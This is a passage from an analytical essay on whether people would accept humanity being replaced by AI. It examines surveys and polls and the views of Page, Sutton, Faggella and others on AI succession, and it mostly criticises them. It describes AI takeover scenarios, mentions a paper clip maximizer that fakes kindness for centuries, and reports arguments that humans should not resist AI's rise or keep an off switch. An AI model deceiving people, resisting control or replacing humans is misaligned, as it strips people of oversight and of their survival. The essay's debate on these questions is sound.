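A defender of Descendants could reply that nobody has a right to be born, and that couples who choose not to have children wrong no one. This is a reasonable defence of the birth-rate version, in which each generation makes its own choice, but it doesn't justify permanently stopping later people from having the children they want. Suppose that after 600 years the remaining 7,800 humans decided to raise large families. They could still reverse the earlier generations' choice if the AIs let them, but if the AIs refused, human extinction would be forced, even if the AIs had treated people kindly until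 then.

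## Who would accept being replaced by AI?

In 2017, FLI ran an online survey to accompany Tegmark's book, asking people what kind of future they wanted. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents. Four of the survey's questions relate to the Conquerors and Descendants scenarios.

| Question | What it reveals about the two scenarios |
|---|---|
| Do you want there to be superintelligent AI? | Both scenarios need it, but so do several futures in which humans survive. |
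| If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control? | Machines are in control in both, but also in Benevolent dictator and Zookeeper. |
| If you get an AI helper, do you want it to be conscious? | Very little, since someone could want an unfeeling helper but conscious heirs. |
| Which of the twelve futures do you prefer? | This is the only question that offers the two scenarios as choices. |

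FLI published the results as charts, and there seems to be no reliable written record of how many people chose Descendants or Conquerors.

In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark roughly summarized some other results from a recent opinion poll that appears to be this survey (Tegmark, 2018). He said that most people wanted superintelligence, and that they agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who should be in charge, and he was amused that some wanted only machines in charge. He found "total disagreement" about what role humans should have.

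The survey was opt-in, so even exact figures would reveal little about the wider public. A random sample of 14,866 people would usually come within one percentage point of the truth, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias if people with unusual views are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 2% of the public would like AI to replace humanity, and these people are five times as likely as everyone else to take a survey about superintelligence. They would then make up about 9% of respondents.

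The descriptions of the scenarios were also far from neutral. The survey page linked to Conn's one-line summaries, in which the Descendants make people feel like happy, proud parents and the Conquerors get "rid of us". Someone who picked Descendants might have trusted the promise of worthy heirs without having read Tegmark's reasons for doubting it. The question asked which future people preferred, not which they expected or would accept, so someone who chose Benevolent dictator might still find Descendants tolerable.

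### What the American public wants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a more conventional poll of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking how each should be developed. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

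Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that 64% into 30% who said never to superintelligence and 34% who would allow it once people could control it safely. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Outright refusal was much less common for expert-level AI, at 17%, than for AI that would surpass humans.

Nobody controls the AIs in either Conquerors or Descendants, so neither scenario seems to meet the condition set by the 34%. But the question was about developing AI, and respondents may have been picturing an accident or a war rather than a lovable robot child. Respondents also rated reasons for not developing advanced AI, which is closer to the subject. The reasons with the most support concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

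The 2017 and 2025 surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't show that people turned against superintelligence between those years. Those who would accept superintelligence once it was safe could also honestly have said yes to the 2017 question.

FLI also campaigns on this issue, and it released the poll with a call to prohibit superintelligence. Tegmark summarized the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including anyone who was unsure.

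Polls by other organisations had broadly similar results, though. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on an AP-NORC poll, reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. The 64% matches FLI's figure by coincidence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to Tegmark's approach by asking just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that respondents did not find these futures desirable. There still seems to be no good poll that asks people directly whether they would accept being replaced by AIs they admired.

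### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Some prominent people in technology have gone much further than the public. In chapter 1 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and entrepreneur Elon Musk at a party that Musk and his then wife hosted in California's Napa Valley in July 2015. The argument lasted into the early hours, and a crowd of guests gathered to listen.

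Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also believed that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He mainly worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over AI. Tegmark calls this position "digital utopianism" and considers Page its most influential supporter.

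Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times, Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning he treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were based on silicon rather than carbon. Tegmark, who tells the story, was not a neutral witness, because Musk had pledged to fund FLI's research programme six months earlier.

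Page's accusation would be fair against someone who thought it was fine to torture a conscious machine because it was a machine. It isn't fair against someone who merely objects to being replaced, because that person can regard machines as equals and still refuse to give up their place to them, just as they can refuse to give a neighbour their house.

The accusation also seems inconsistent with Page's remark at dinner that evening that the question of machine consciousness was a red herring. Discrimination is usually wrong because it harms somebody, and if the machines felt nothing, it is hard to see whom Musk was wronging.

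Page's argument about the galaxy also leaves out a step. Even if only digital life can travel between the stars, humans could stay on Earth while it did. His worry about delay is weak because digital life, like the paper clip maximizer that fakes kindness for a thousand years, would lose almost nothing by waiting a century, unless some other disaster struck first.

Musk may since have moved closer to Page. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces a post from October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then does little else. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That's a natural reading, though Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen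 to humans.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton has made the most systematic case for AI succession. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, and he received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. He was already defending digital utopianism at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015. Ten years later, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument with four steps:

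1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AIs or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI.

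The first step doesn't fully support his conclusion, because countries can ban one dangerous thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Tegmark's TED talk gives the example of biological and chemical weapons, which governments banned after biologists and chemists pushed them to. Superintelligence would probably be harder to ban because it promises much more money and power, but that doesn't make a ban impossible.

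The fourth step also stops short of replacement. Humans have far more power than elephants, yet elephants still exist. If the successors are augmented humans, some people alive today might be among them, which would be a very different future from the two scenarios in which no humans are left.

Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. Until now, he says, the most interesting things in the world have been replicators such as plants and animals, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, so their makers can understand and change them, and AIs will be able to design other AIs. He ranks this shift from replication to design with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the universe's four great stages. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them,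 or as strangers and be horrified.

Patel agreed with all four steps but found the family comparison less comforting. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks humanity's record is pretty bad. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have been sick of the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed.

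This seems to me the right objection, because a bad present is a reason to want a better future, not just a different one.

Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning their whole lives. Sutton wondered whether there are any universal values to teach, but he agreed that people should try to make change voluntary rather than impose it. By that standard, Conquerors is unacceptable, and so is Descendants if anyone has to enforce the one-child policy.

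He has sounded less protective elsewhere. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which he compares an AI's off switch to a button for turning off a misbehaving child. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he considers it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and thinks humans should not resist their rise.

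He may well be right about slavery if AIs turn out to be conscious. But parents who would never want an off switch for their children still expect the police to stop a grown child who is killing people. And the victims of a massacre lose their lives regardless of how much anyone values their DNA.

### Worthy successors and the people who want them

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks guests on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, how people should define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view, describes Faggella's as close to mystical. Faggella believes that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. He values what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean the spark of life.

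Faggella's position is much nearer to Descendants than to Conquerors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as one of the more nuanced successionists, who explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans, but notes that this position still leaves room for a digital species to replace them.

It is hard to decide which successors are worthy. If humans can judge, they will presumably use human standards, and a successor that meets those standards might have good reason to keep humans around. If the successor's values are beyond human understanding, nobody can tell whether it is worthy until it is too late to stop it.

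Faggella seems to know how unusual his view is. In September 2025, he held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026), Faggella told Carson he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

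The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks that few people hold such views, but he worries that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence", Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. Their influence is a reason to take them seriously even if nearly all of the public disagrees, because in both of Tegmark's scenarios whoever builds the AI could make the decisive choices.

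Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues that the word "successionism" makes the group look smaller than it is. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), they write that many people in technology reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species. These people hope to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls this pro-extinctionist too. Somebody who looks forward to being uploaded might still hate Descendants, because it doesn't offer the last humans that option.

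A more common attitude in San Francisco may be that humans should survive but give up control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes conversations with people there who see "handover" to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a big lab, told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option after superintelligence, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. In Tegmark's terms, this is closer to Benevolent dictator than to Descendants. Teslo asks where most of humanity gets to consent to it, and a handover that ended in extinction would need their consent even more.

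### Would the good things carry over?

Some critics would accept AI successors in principle but doubt that real AIs would deserve to replace humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept them if they had certain things that make human life valuable, such as consciousness. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that today's AIs have nothing resembling them.

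He would also want many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, but copies working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation.

His list ends with interests such as art, science and philosophy. Almost any AI would have some of these. Even a paper clip maximizer would study physics to help it make more paper clips. But it would have no such reason to write music, and if human art grew out of particular features of human life, a successor might never make any.

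Alexander's list is useful because it separates what an AI needs to succeed from what would make its success worth having. Competition favours the first, but nothing guarantees the second, so a successor could be better than humans at everything it tried and still lack most of what its admirers hoped for.

A reader's comment on *The memetics of AI successionism*, a LessWrong post, sums this up in the slogan "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Another slogan in the comment is "Let future people choose AI, not us". That one might appeal even to successionists, because humanity could still choose to hand over to AI later but couldn't undo its own extinction. It wouldn't persuade Sutton, who thinks the handover will happen whatever people choose.

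### From friendly AI to a call for prohibition

In the 2018 TED talk, Tegmark said that some of his colleagues were fine with AI taking over and even causing human extinction, as long as people felt that the AIs were like their children. As in the book, he doubted that anyone could be sure of the AIs' values or consciousness. He also asked whether the people who don't want human extinction shouldn't have a say too, a point that gets much less attention in his account of Descendants.

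Tegmark wasn't against superintelligence at the time. He said that staying with today's technology would be suicide from a cosmic perspective, because an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. He also didn't want to keep a superintelligence locked up as an enslaved god. He preferred what Yudkowsky calls "friendly AI", which is free but treats people well because it shares their values. He said that if people could build that, "it could be awesome".

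By 2025, Tegmark wanted development of superintelligence to stop until certain conditions were met. That October, FLI launched a statement calling for a prohibition, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated later than the launch), gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Stuart Russell, who signed, described the statement as just a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

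The first condition is stricter than what Tegmark hoped for in 2018. A superintelligence that treated people well but that nobody could control would seem to fail it. The Descendants scenario would fail it too, even if the robot children were as good as they seemed.

He had asked about people having a say, and the second condition requires it. But the statement doesn't define "strong" buy-in, so if 80% of people welcomed machine heirs and 20% did not want humanity to end, it is unclear whether the 20% could prevent the replacement.
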